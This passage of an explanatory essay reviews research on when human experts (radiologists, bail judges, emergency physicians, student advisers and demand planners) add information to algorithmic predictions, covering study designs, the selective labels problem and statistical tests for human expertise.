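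Separating the roles keeps radiologists from combining their information with the AI's badly, but each decision then leaves out either what a radiologist would have noticed or the AI's evidence. That loss is reasonable to accept if radiologists can't learn to combine the two. Amin and colleagues suggest that training or better interfaces might reduce correlation neglect and so widen the range of AI systems worth showing to people.

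Before starting, the radiologists in the experiment learned how the AI worked and how accurate it was, looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer questions about it correctly. About 60% had already used AI tools for radiology. The radiologists knew from the instructions that the AI used only the X-ray, but they weren't taught how to allow for what they had already seen there. So the experiment shows that a general introduction isn't enough, but leaves open whether practice with feedback on overlapping evidence would help.

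Training people simply to trust the AI more could backfire. In the example with the shadow, suppose the AI's sign is new half the time. The average extra error is 0.047 at b = 0.26 and rises to 0.080 at b = 1, the same as ignoring the AI. The best single weight is about 0.45. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, find the same trade-off in a general model, where too little trust can partly make up for double-counting. They also estimated that 643 people answering multiple-choice questions gave AI advice a weight of about 0.29, close to the radiologists' 0.26. In their simulation, correcting people's trust would add about 2.6 percentage points to accuracy with GPT-4o and almost nothing with a weaker model.

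Some evidence hints that radiologists differ in ways that training might affect. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data on all 227 radiologists and found that, among those who were equally accurate, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This is only an association, so it doesn't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help. Experience also changes how much radiologists defer to an AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the lung blood clots that an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. This increase in agreement doesn't necessarily mean that their judgment improved.

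Developers could instead change the AI. Alex Moehring, another of the experiment's researchers, points out in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly less accurate AI might help people more if it relied on information they don't already have. People would then have less information to double-count.

A hospital could also use a formula to combine the probabilities, as the researchers did to reach 0.88. Radiologists would report their own probabilities without seeing the AI's, and software would merge the two. This uses information from both, but it takes a radiologist's time on every case. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might also start to report strategically. For instance, a radiologist who expects the software to dilute her opinion might exaggerate it.

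CheXpert dates from 2019, and a current system would probably leave radiologists less to find in the image. One that also read the patient's notes would have some of the contextual information that only the radiologists had before. The best division of cases would therefore need re-estimating for each new system, and more cases would probably go to the AI. Whether a stronger AI would also do more harm through double-counting depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the radiologist's. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who ignores this overlap but gives the AI's evidence only a quarter of its proper weight can lose accuracy from a more capable AI only if she already has more than seven-eighths of the evidence it uses. If she gave that evidence full weight, the threshold would be one half.

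## Bail judges who override a risk score

Most of the results from the radiology experiment are averages over many experts, which can hide large differences between them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured such differences among 62 bail judges who could overrule a risk score. Most of the judges did worse than the score would have done alone, but about a tenth seem to have done better.

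### What the judges saw

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free or stays in jail until trial. The researchers studied a large mid-Atlantic American city where the law directs judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct. Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again. The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020.

The city's algorithm was a simple points system based on facts such as the defendant's age, age at first arrest, earlier arrests and convictions, pending charges, and probation or parole status. Judges saw one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. The system recommended detaining the roughly 16% of defendants who scored 6 for new arrests and releasing all others, often with regular check-ins.

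The same report contained facts the algorithm didn't use, including the defendant's race, gender, address and phone number, and a full description of the charges. A court officer could add warnings, such as that the defendant had threatened a witness or showed signs of mental illness. Judges usually made up their minds from this report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the report held most of what they knew about the case.

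Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The algorithm did have some influence, since release rates fell by about 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed. Of the defendants who went free despite a recommendation to detain, 82% did so by paying bail, so their release depended partly on whether they had the money, as well as on the judge's decision.

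### Outcomes that only a release reveals

When a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It makes the algorithm hard to evaluate, because the algorithm would have released some of the people whom judges detained. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if we assume all of those people would have behaved well, but zero if we assume they all would have misbehaved.

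Judges also differ in leniency, which makes their records harder to compare. Suppose that 60 out of 100 defendants each have a 10% risk of misconduct and the other 40 each have a 30% risk. A judge who releases only the first 60 can expect misconduct from 10% of the people she releases, and a judge who releases all 100 can expect it from 18%. The two may be equally good at predicting risk and differ only in how much of it they will accept, even though the first judge's record looks better.

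Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. On this test, a judge could do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by releasing more or fewer of them.

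That still leaves the question of how the low-scoring defendants whom judges detained would have behaved. The researchers estimated this from differences between judges:

1. They took all the defendants with scores below some cutoff. Judges work in shifts, and within a shift it is close to random which judge gets which case, so each judge's share of these defendants should be about equally risky.
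2. For each judge, they worked out what percentage of these defendants went free and what percentage of those released then misbehaved.
3. They fitted a line through the 62 results and extended it to a release rate of 100%, to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff had gone free.
4. They repeated this for nine cutoffs and joined up the estimates, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

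For example, if judges who release 80% of a group see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%, the line through those two points reaches 14% at full release. In the real data, the estimated misconduct rate was 11.5% if the algorithm released the 69% of defendants with the lowest scores, 13.8% if it released everyone it recommended releasing, and 14.7% if it released everyone.

The method depends on extending the line correctly, but the extension is usually short because many judges released nearly all of their low-scoring defendants. As a check, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, then assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. Between 87% and 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm under these assumptions.

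### Most judges did worse than the score

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They calculate that the city could have followed the algorithm and prevented about 300 offences a year without releasing fewer people.

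They also estimate that nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random. This result is less secure. Misconduct among the people released averaged 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among those they detained, which would mean judges were jailing people who were safer than the ones they released. That is possible, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so it could easily be slightly too low.

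The comparison with random release also varies much more with the method and the definition of misconduct than the comparison with the algorithm does.

| Analysis | Judges who did worse than the algorithm | Judges who did worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curved instead of straight lines | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
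| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrests for violence only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

The third row is the least reliable, because cases are close to randomly assigned only within a shift. The row for violence shows that the judges also did badly at preventing violent crime, which undercuts the defence that they tolerated missed court dates in order to prevent more serious crimes. The case against letting a typical judge overrule this algorithm is therefore strong, even if the comparison with a coin toss is overstated.

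### Were the best judges just lucky?

The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants. A misconduct rate based on 500 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. So if every judge had an average caseload and was really 2.4 points worse than the algorithm, about four of the 62 would still have appeared to beat it by chance. A judge with little more than 100 cases, as some had, would have appeared to beat it more than a quarter of the time.

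In the raw results, 24% of judges beat the algorithm. To correct for luck, the researchers treated each judge's result as true performance plus random error, and estimated how widely true performance varied. This reduced the share to 10%. Another method, which assumes less about how skill is distributed, gave 8%.

The 10% estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so it alone can't rule out a true share close to zero. The estimate also ranges from 2% to 24% depending on the choices in the table.

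There is better evidence that judges differ in skill. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict performance in the later one, which wouldn't work if the differences between judges were just luck. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, each extra point of predicted misconduct relative to the algorithm was associated with 0.69 extra points in the later half (standard error 0.27). After correction for noise, the correlation between predicted and later performance was 0.64.

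However, the best judges could be consistently better than their colleagues without being better than the algorithm. A more direct test would be to check whether the judges who beat the algorithm in the earlier half, as a group, beat it again in the later half.

Fewer judges would beat a stronger algorithm. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the same inputs as the city's points system, and it reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points on average. About 95% of judges did worse than this model. So some of the judges who beat the points system may have done so only because it used its inputs poorly.

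### What the better judges may have known

Angelova and colleagues compared 19 judges they classed as high-skill with the other 43 to find out what the better judges did differently. The high-skill group is broader than the top tenth. It includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them probably did do worse.

The high-skill judges and the other judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it used. The researchers then built a model of each group that predicted its decisions from those facts alone. Both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges' decisions led to 1.7 percentage points less misconduct than their model's, while the other judges' decisions led to about 2.8 points more than their model's. The researchers infer that both groups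 used information the algorithm lacked, and that it helped the high-skill judges and misled the others.

Luck could produce the same pattern, though. The researchers sorted the judges by their results, and a judge's good luck can't be predicted from a defendant's age or criminal record, so it would look like private information. When they added other facts from the report to the models, such as homelessness, a missing phone number and the officer's warnings, nearly all of the high-skill group's advantage remained unexplained. That is puzzling if judges decided mainly from the report. Perhaps the better judges noticed details in the description of the charges that the researchers' categories missed.

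Some other differences between the groups are more informative, because luck with defendants wouldn't produce them. One is how judges reacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge had usually not released that person, and the arrest revealed almost nothing about the next defendants. Yet over the following four shifts, the release rate of judges outside the high-skill group fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

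The less skilled judges also seem to have given too much weight to weak evidence. They were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, although such an address is a poor predictor of misconduct. For the high-skill judges, the difference was only 3 points. The less skilled judges were relatively lenient when the officer had recorded a warning about the defendant, even though those warnings did predict misconduct.

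In a later survey, 28 of the judges rated how much various facts mattered when they decided whether to require bail money. High-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. It makes sense that financial resources would matter, because a judge who sets bail without knowing what a defendant can afford doesn't really control whether that defendant goes free, and people with savings aren't necessarily safer to release.

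The judges' decisions were broadly consistent with their answers. For defendants with the same score, the high-skill group required bail money about 10 percentage points less often. It ordered drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often and supervision 13 points more often.

These orders suggest another explanation for the high-skill judges' results. Treatment and supervision might prevent misconduct, so a judge who ordered them wisely could beat the algorithm without being any better at predicting who was dangerous. The comparison can't distinguish this explanation from better prediction, because it holds each defendant's risk fixed regardless of the conditions the judge imposes. The city would have good reason to value such a judge, but her success wouldn't show that she could predict the algorithm's errors.

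Judges' decisions also depend on how they expect others to react. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and misconduct changed little. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, perhaps because a recommendation protects judges from blame if something goes wrong.

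Angelova and colleagues call their evidence about what the better judges knew "suggestive", which seems right. The evidence that some judges are much better than others is considerably stronger.

### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2025) reports interim results from 1,891 cases. In a random half of them, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. Seeing it made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review, similarly found that such tools have modest effects or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. It would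 have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it, without clearly identifying more of those who did.

The researchers used randomisation to deal with the selective labels problem. Because they assigned cases at random, the share of defendants who would behave well if released without a deposit should be the same with and without the assessment. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, he must be requiring unnecessary bail from correspondingly fewer. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in errors between the two groups, even though nobody can observe either group's total. The algorithm decided no cases alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for how its decisions would have compared. Those limits were narrow enough to show that the algorithm was too harsh.

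The two studies conflict less than they seem, because Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare the judge and the algorithm at equal release rates. The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. The main measure of error gave equal weight to each unnecessary demand for bail and each release that went wrong, so demanding bail more often can easily make either one look worse at predicting.

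Suppose that 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime if released without a deposit, and that a court requires bail from defendants chosen at random. It will be wrong in 27.5% of cases if it requires bail from 25% of defendants, and in 37.4% if it requires bail from 36%. The second policy's error rate is about 10 percentage points higher, although neither policy involves any skill.

In Dane County, the gap was clearest for violent crime, which is also the rarest kind of misconduct. The researchers varied the weights given to the two errors, and for violent crime the judge was preferable even if demanding bail unnecessarily was only about a third as bad as a release that went wrong. For missed court dates, the judge was preferable only if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.6 times as bad. The researchers also gave Llama 3, an older language model, the same facts as the assessment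 and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also too harsh, but it likewise used its own cutoff.

So the trial is good evidence against letting this algorithm set bail with its existing cutoff, but much weaker evidence that the judge knew something about individual defendants that the algorithm missed, since anyone could have corrected the excessive harshness by raising the cutoff. To find out whether the judge was better at telling defendants apart, the researchers would need to compare him with the algorithm when both required bail equally often.

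### Whose overrides to allow

The average effect of overrides in the mid-Atlantic city combines two very different groups.

| Judges | Share of cases | Misconduct compared with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill group (19) | 21% | 1.5 points lower |
| Other judges (43) | 79% | 3.5 points higher |
| All judges (62) | 100% | 2.4 points higher |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that banning all overrides would reduce misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, while banning them only for the 43 weaker judges would reduce it by 2.7. The extra 0.3 is probably too optimistic, because the researchers used the same results to choose the high-skill group and to measure its performance. Most of the benefit would come from restricting the weaker judges.

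The high-skill group matters more for efficiency. If even a few judges can reliably improve on the algorithm's ranking, the algorithm isn't efficient relative to them, and so it isn't efficient relative to the court as a whole. Someone who saw only the average across judges would have no reason to suspect this.

Without long records, the city would have trouble finding these judges. Experience, gender, party and legal training didn't reliably predict which judges were in the high-skill group. Only a police background did, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the facts that skilled judges rely on. If those facts explain the judges' success, the algorithm could use them in every case, and even the best judges would have less to add.

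The other 43 judges may also know something useful. The study didn't test whether adding their opinions to the score would improve its predictions, as researchers have done with emergency physicians. Bail records are badly suited to such a test because they show a judge's opinion only as a decision to release or detain. Outcomes exist only for the people released, so every defendant with a known outcome has the same recorded opinion. If judges wrote down a probability of misconduct before each decision, researchers could at least check whether, among released defendants with the same score, those the judge rated riskier misbehaved more often.

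## Emergency physicians who know something the risk score does not

Hospitals can often learn a patient's outcome whether or not a physician admitted them, so their records largely avoid the selective labels problem that makes bail records hard to use. *Auditing for Human Expertise* uses such records to test directly whether emergency physicians have information that a simple risk score lacks. The physicians made far more mistakes than the score would have, but they could distinguish between patients with the same score.

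### A worse forecaster with extra information

The paper starts with an imaginary expert who forecasts an outcome Y. Y is the sum of two facts, X and U, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. X can be anything from −2 to 2 and U anything from −1 to 1, with all values equally likely. An algorithm has only X and makes the best possible forecast from it, which is X itself. The expert knows both facts but reasons crudely. She counts each as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, and her forecasts contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1.

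The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Rescaling her forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible reduces her error only to 1.92. But she knows something about U. Anyone who has X can subtract its +1 or −1 from her forecast to get a rough indication of U. Adding a quarter of the difference to the algorithm's forecast lowers its mean squared error to 1.21.

Suppose a second expert ignores U and forecasts +1 or −1 from X alone, with the same random errors. Her mean squared error is also 2.67, but her forecasts can't improve the algorithm's at all. Comparing the two experts' accuracy therefore wouldn't show which of them was worth consulting.

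### Swapping the physicians' decisions

The test starts from the null hypothesis that the expert adds nothing to the algorithm's inputs. If X now stands for all of those inputs, H for the expert's judgment and Y for the outcome, the null hypothesis is that

Y is independent of H, given X.

In other words, among patients with the same inputs, those whom physicians admit are no more likely to turn out seriously ill than those whom they send home. The researchers test this as follows:

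1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the physicians' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count the mistakes in the resulting data.
4. Repeat the coin tosses 1,000 times, and see how often the swapped data contain as few mistakes as the real data.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real data are one more random arrangement and should contain a typical number of mistakes. If they contain fewer mistakes than nearly all the swapped versions, the physicians probably knew something beyond the inputs. The test doesn't require a theory of how physicians think or how the inputs affect risk.

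A swap makes a difference only when the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two was seriously ill. The swap adds one missed case and one needless admission if they admitted the seriously ill patient, and removes one of each if they admitted the other. Whether a swap helps therefore doesn't depend on how much worse a missed case is than a needless admission.

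### The bleeding study

The study covered 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician decided whether to admit each one. A standard aid for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and gives points for facts such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. Guidelines advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

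The researchers counted a case as serious if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of cases were serious.

| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
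| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Physicians are right less often than the most accurate cutoff (55% against 79%) because they admit many people needlessly to avoid missing serious cases. The cutoff would send home 27% of those cases. For every 100 patients, it would prevent about 35 needless admissions but miss about 11 more serious cases than the physicians do. A hospital should therefore prefer the physicians if it considers a missed case more than about three times as bad as a needless admission.

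As with the bail judges, comparing the score and the physicians at similar levels of caution is fairer. Admitting everyone who scores above 0 catches about as many serious cases as the physicians do, and sends home slightly fewer of the patients without a serious condition. Raising the cutoff by one point misses a few more serious cases but spares many more people a hospital stay. The score competes well with the physicians, but it is not nearly as far ahead as the accuracy figures suggest.

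The swapping test gave a much clearer result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse, 2 made them better, and 956 made no difference. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the inputs, each of the 44 swaps that made a difference would have been like a coin toss, and the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in ten billion.

The researchers didn't identify what the physicians knew. The physicians may have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include these drugs, and they may not appear in the records of someone who rarely sees a doctor. The physicians' advantage doesn't seem to come only from the score's rounding of measurements into broad categories. No two patients had exactly the same measurements, but when the researchers swapped the decisions within each of the 1,000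 closest pairs, 36 swaps made the decisions worse and 6 made them better.

The physicians' own decisions could have created some of the advantage. Only an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure in hospital, so someone whose bleeding would have stopped by itself might count as serious if admitted but not if sent home. The researchers argue that this is a small problem because a specialist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure. They also couldn't track patients who went home and later sought care in a different hospital system, which makes some decisions to send people home look better than they were. Both problems would exaggerate what the physicians knew, but they seem unlikely to explain a ratio of 42 to 2.

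### Patients an algorithm can't tell apart

If the result is right, no algorithm limited to those nine inputs could fully replace the physicians' judgment. But their extra information may matter little in practice. The physicians put 2 of the 44 informative pairs the wrong way round, while random swapping would get 22 wrong on average. Those 20 additional pairs amount to 40 mistakes among 2,000 patients, so the information improved accuracy by only about two percentage points.

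The gain is small partly because the physicians admitted nearly everyone. A physician who puts the risk at 20% and one who puts it at 90% may both admit the patient, so the decision shows little of what they think about the risk. Their stated probabilities might have been considerably more useful.

It is also hard to tell which patients benefit from a physician's opinion. Even with only nine inputs, 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, and most groups had just a handful of people. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, get round this by forming larger groups that a whole family of algorithms can't usefully subdivide. They call a group S algorithmically indistinguishable if every algorithm f in the family satisfies

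|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for some small number α. Within such a group, no algorithm's predictions rise and fall much with the outcomes. If an expert's judgments do, they contain something that the whole family lacks.

The researchers also prove a minimum for how much this can help. If somebody fits a straight line that predicts outcomes from the expert's judgments within the group, its mean squared error will be lower than any of the algorithms' by at least

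4 Cov(H, Y | X in S)² − 2α.

The factor of 4 appears because fitting the line reduces the error by Cov(H, Y)²/Var(H), and the variance of a judgment between 0 and 1 is at most one quarter.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* applies this method to the same bleeding patients. The family consisted of small decision trees, which sort patients using up to three successive questions about the inputs or the score. The method produced seven groups, and the physicians' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups. On 724 patients held back for testing, adding those decisions reduced the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362. With so few patients, an improvement of that size could be due to chance.

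The researchers then considered rules that admit everyone in a group, send everyone home, or leave the group to the physicians. One rule left only one of the seven groups to the physicians and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of serious cases and needlessly admitted 53.6% of the other patients, compared with 77.0% for the physicians. That would be a large reduction in needless admissions, but guidelines require an algorithm to catch at least 99% of serious cases. The figures also probably overstate the rule's performance, because the researchers chose the best of 2,187 possible rules using the same patients on whom they measured performance.

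Better predictions also don't always change decisions, as Shah and colleagues found with radiologists. If a hospital admits everyone with a risk above 5%, a physician who correctly lowers the estimate of a patient's risk from 60% to 30% will still admit the patient.

### Missing inputs and bad inference

An AI system can fall short because it lacks a relevant fact or because it reasons badly from the facts it has. The physicians' advantage over the score seems to come mainly from facts the score lacked, since the patients in each pair had identical inputs. An X-ray study by Alur and colleagues seems to show models reasoning badly from the facts they had. In 148 of 500 patients, eight leading models all diagnosed a collapsed lung. The published figures imply that 42 of those patients did not have one, according to a majority vote of five radiologists.

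The researchers compared the models with three other radiologists, who saw only the same X-rays. One correctly cleared 18 of the 42 healthy patients but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106 with a collapsed lung. Letting this radiologist overrule the models would have raised the number of correct diagnoses from 106 to 107, and letting one of the others do so would have lowered it to 97. Even so, 51% of the patients the first radiologist cleared were healthy, compared with 21% of the rest. Using those two percentages as the patients' probabilities of being healthy, instead of one figure for the whole group, would have cut the mean squared error from 0.203 to 0.187.

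These radiologists had no facts about the patients that the models lacked, so they seem to have interpreted some of the images better. But they may instead have shared some mistakes with the five radiologists who set the standard. Or, because the researchers used the models' yes-or-no answers, they may have missed that the probabilities behind those answers already separated some of the same patients.

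The two kinds of failure add up neatly. Let f be the AI's prediction, m the best prediction anyone could make from its inputs, and g* the best from those inputs and the human's judgment together. Then

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − g*)²] + E[(g* − m)²] + E[(m − f)²].

The first term on the right is the error that nobody could remove with this information. The second measures how much the human's judgment adds to the inputs, and the third is the error from the AI's bad inference. The table applies this to the example with X and U, assuming the human can report U exactly.

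| Algorithm | Mean squared error | Due to missing inputs | Due to bad inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has X, forecasts X | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Has X, forecasts +1 or −1 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Has X and U, counts each as +1 or −1 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

None of the three is efficient relative to someone who knows X and U and how they affect the outcome. The first already makes the best use of the information it has, so more intelligence would not fix it unless someone also gave it U. The third needs no new facts, and a more capable system could correct its error without help. KataGo's blind spot was of this third kind, since the program's input always included the whole board.

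Human advantages that come from an AI's bad inference are therefore likely to shrink as AI systems improve, while those that come from missing inputs will last until somebody supplies the inputs. The Glasgow-Blatchford score dates from 2000 and simply adds up points. An AI that also had the patient's medication list, the nurse's notes and the full laboratory results might account for much of what the physicians knew. The physicians might still need to ask about blood thinners, even if they no longer had to judge what the answer meant.

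An algorithm may also lack information because of how somebody prepared its data. Alur and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people looked at photographs of teams and guessed whether they had solved an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm given 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people in it, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. People's guesses still helped to predict success among teams that the algorithm rated alike. But the algorithm had only those facts, while people saw the photographs themselves, so their guesses might have added much less to the predictions of a model that could process the photographs directly.

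### Testing a particular AI system

An analyst can test an AI system rather than its inputs by pairing cases that received the same prediction. The researchers did this for the bleeding score with 1,000 pairs of patients. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair made the decisions worse in 36 pairs and better in 3. The same method works for a model whose inputs are too complicated to match, such as images or pages of notes.

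A hospital would ask physicians for a probability before they saw the AI's, and wait for the outcomes. It would then pair patients with almost equal AI predictions, swap the physicians' probabilities at random, and compare the squared errors. If two patients have outcomes y₁ and y₂ and the physicians gave them probabilities h₁ and h₂, swapping changes the total squared error by

2(y₁ − y₂)(h₁ − h₂).

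Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, so a physician who puts every patient's risk 20 points too high isn't penalised. Overreaction doesn't hide useful information either. A physician who forecast 95% for every worrying patient would do as well on this test as one who gave the correct 50%, if both gave all other patients 25%.

If the physicians pass, the AI's prediction doesn't contain everything they know, because the AI lacks an input, makes poor use of the inputs it has, or both. Testing whether the physicians' judgments also add information to the inputs can help separate these explanations. If they add information to the AI's output but not to its inputs, the problem is more likely to be poor use of the inputs, as long as both tests had enough cases to detect an advantage.

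If the physicians fail this test, the AI may still not be efficient. Pairing patients with equal predictions hides any error those patients share, so an AI that put everyone's risk ten points too high could pass. The basic version of the test also detects only experts whose judgments point in the right direction, so it would miss the sales manager from the earlier example, whose exaggerated forecasts were a useful sign that the AI was wrong in the same direction.

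### When the expert's action changes the outcome

The test is harder to interpret when experts act on what they know. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to student advising at Georgia State University. In a randomised trial there, specially trained advisers used an algorithm that flagged at-risk students, and their students' six-year graduation rate rose by 7%. The advisers had logged which of 20 kinds of action they took at each meeting. The researchers matched students with similar backgrounds, swapped the recorded actions between them, and checked whether the real actions predicted grades or re-enrolment better than the swapped ones.

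Five kinds of action, which made up 67% of everything the advisers had logged, predicted results in ways that the students' background data couldn't explain. But suppose 80% of students who received a recommended schedule came back the next term, compared with 60% of similar students who didn't receive one. The schedule might have helped them, but the adviser might instead have offered it to students who already seemed committed, or students who planned to return might have asked for it.

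Schechtman and colleagues call an adviser's action expertly targeted if the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, the action helped the student, and it helped more because of that information. They prove that data on students' backgrounds, advisers' actions and later results can't alone establish that an action was expertly targeted, because different causal processes can produce exactly the same data.

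The advisers' notes offer some evidence about which explanation is right. Three of the five actions predicted worse results. One of these was telling a student to book an appointment, which is unlikely to lower grades. In 109 comments, advisers said they did this because the student was disengaged, for example after missing a meeting. They had apparently noticed trouble that the background data didn't show. Other notes record students asking for help with next term's schedule, which probably explains part of the link between schedules and re-enrolment.

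As with the bail judges who ordered treatment, efficiency depends on whether the advisers could predict results, not on whether they improved them. An adviser who notices missed meetings has information that could make the algorithm's forecast more accurate.

The evidence that these advisers had private information is weaker than the evidence about the physicians. The researchers matched students on facts known when they enrolled, not on their later grades, so an adviser who simply reacted to a bad grade could appear to have private information. The five results were also only just statistically significant, with adjusted p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. And because the algorithm's risk scores weren't available, nobody could test the advisers against its predictions. A better study would have advisers write down a forecast before acting, then randomly vary which students got the recommended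 help.

### Poor matches and small samples

The test can wrongly credit experts with private information when the paired cases aren't alike enough. If one patient has slightly lower blood pressure than the other, a physician may rightly judge the two differently using only facts the algorithm also has. *Auditing for Human Expertise* shows this problem using simulated experts who had no private information and cases with three continuous inputs. When the researchers paired all 500 cases in each simulation, however poor the matches, the test wrongly found expertise every time.

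The paper's guarantee against such mistakes also weakens quickly as pairs accumulate. With L pairs, imperfect matching can raise the chance of a false alarm by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where ε measures how far the worst-matched pair is from a fair coin toss. If ε is one percentage point, 100 pairs can raise that chance by up to 63 percentage points. This is a worst case, but it makes a positive result hard to trust when the inputs are numerous and exact matches are rare. Using only the closest pairs reduces the risk but discards data.

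With few pairs, the test can easily miss real expertise. In another set of simulations, the researchers gave each pair one "yes" and one "no" outcome and had the expert say which was which. For the test to detect expertise 80% of the time, the expert had to be right about three times in four with 25 pairs, but only about 60% of the time with 150. Real data are much less informative, because the two cases in most pairs have the same outcome or the same decision. When the researchers used only the 100 closest pairs from the bleeding study, 5 swaps made the decisions worse and 1 made them better, for a p-value of 0.061. A hospital with no more data than that could easily have concluded that its physicians had no useful knowledge beyond the score.

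## Demand planners who adjust computer forecasts

In many manufacturing and retail companies, software forecasts how much of each product will sell next week or next month, and demand planners then raise or lower some of the forecasts. These companies produce thousands of overrides and soon see actual sales. Each override also has a direction and a size, so researchers can find out which kinds help and which hurt.

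### What planners at four companies got right and wrong

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts from makers of drugs, food and cleaning products and from a national retailer. The software mostly extrapolated each product's past sales. Staff from departments such as sales, marketing and production then met to review the forecasts, and changed them to account for promotions, price changes, the weather and other things that the software's data left out. The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer about 9%.

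On average, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests planners were too optimistic about sales.

The researchers' 2006 working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, shows that the direction of an adjustment mattered a lot. When the manufacturers' planners lowered a forecast, the average percentage error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%. When they raised one, it rose from 29.1% to 39.6%. A few very bad adjustments caused much of that increase, because the median error after upward adjustments fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%. Percentage errors can also be larger for forecasts that are too high. If a company sells 50 units, a forecast of 150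 is 200% too high, but no forecast can be more than 100% too low.

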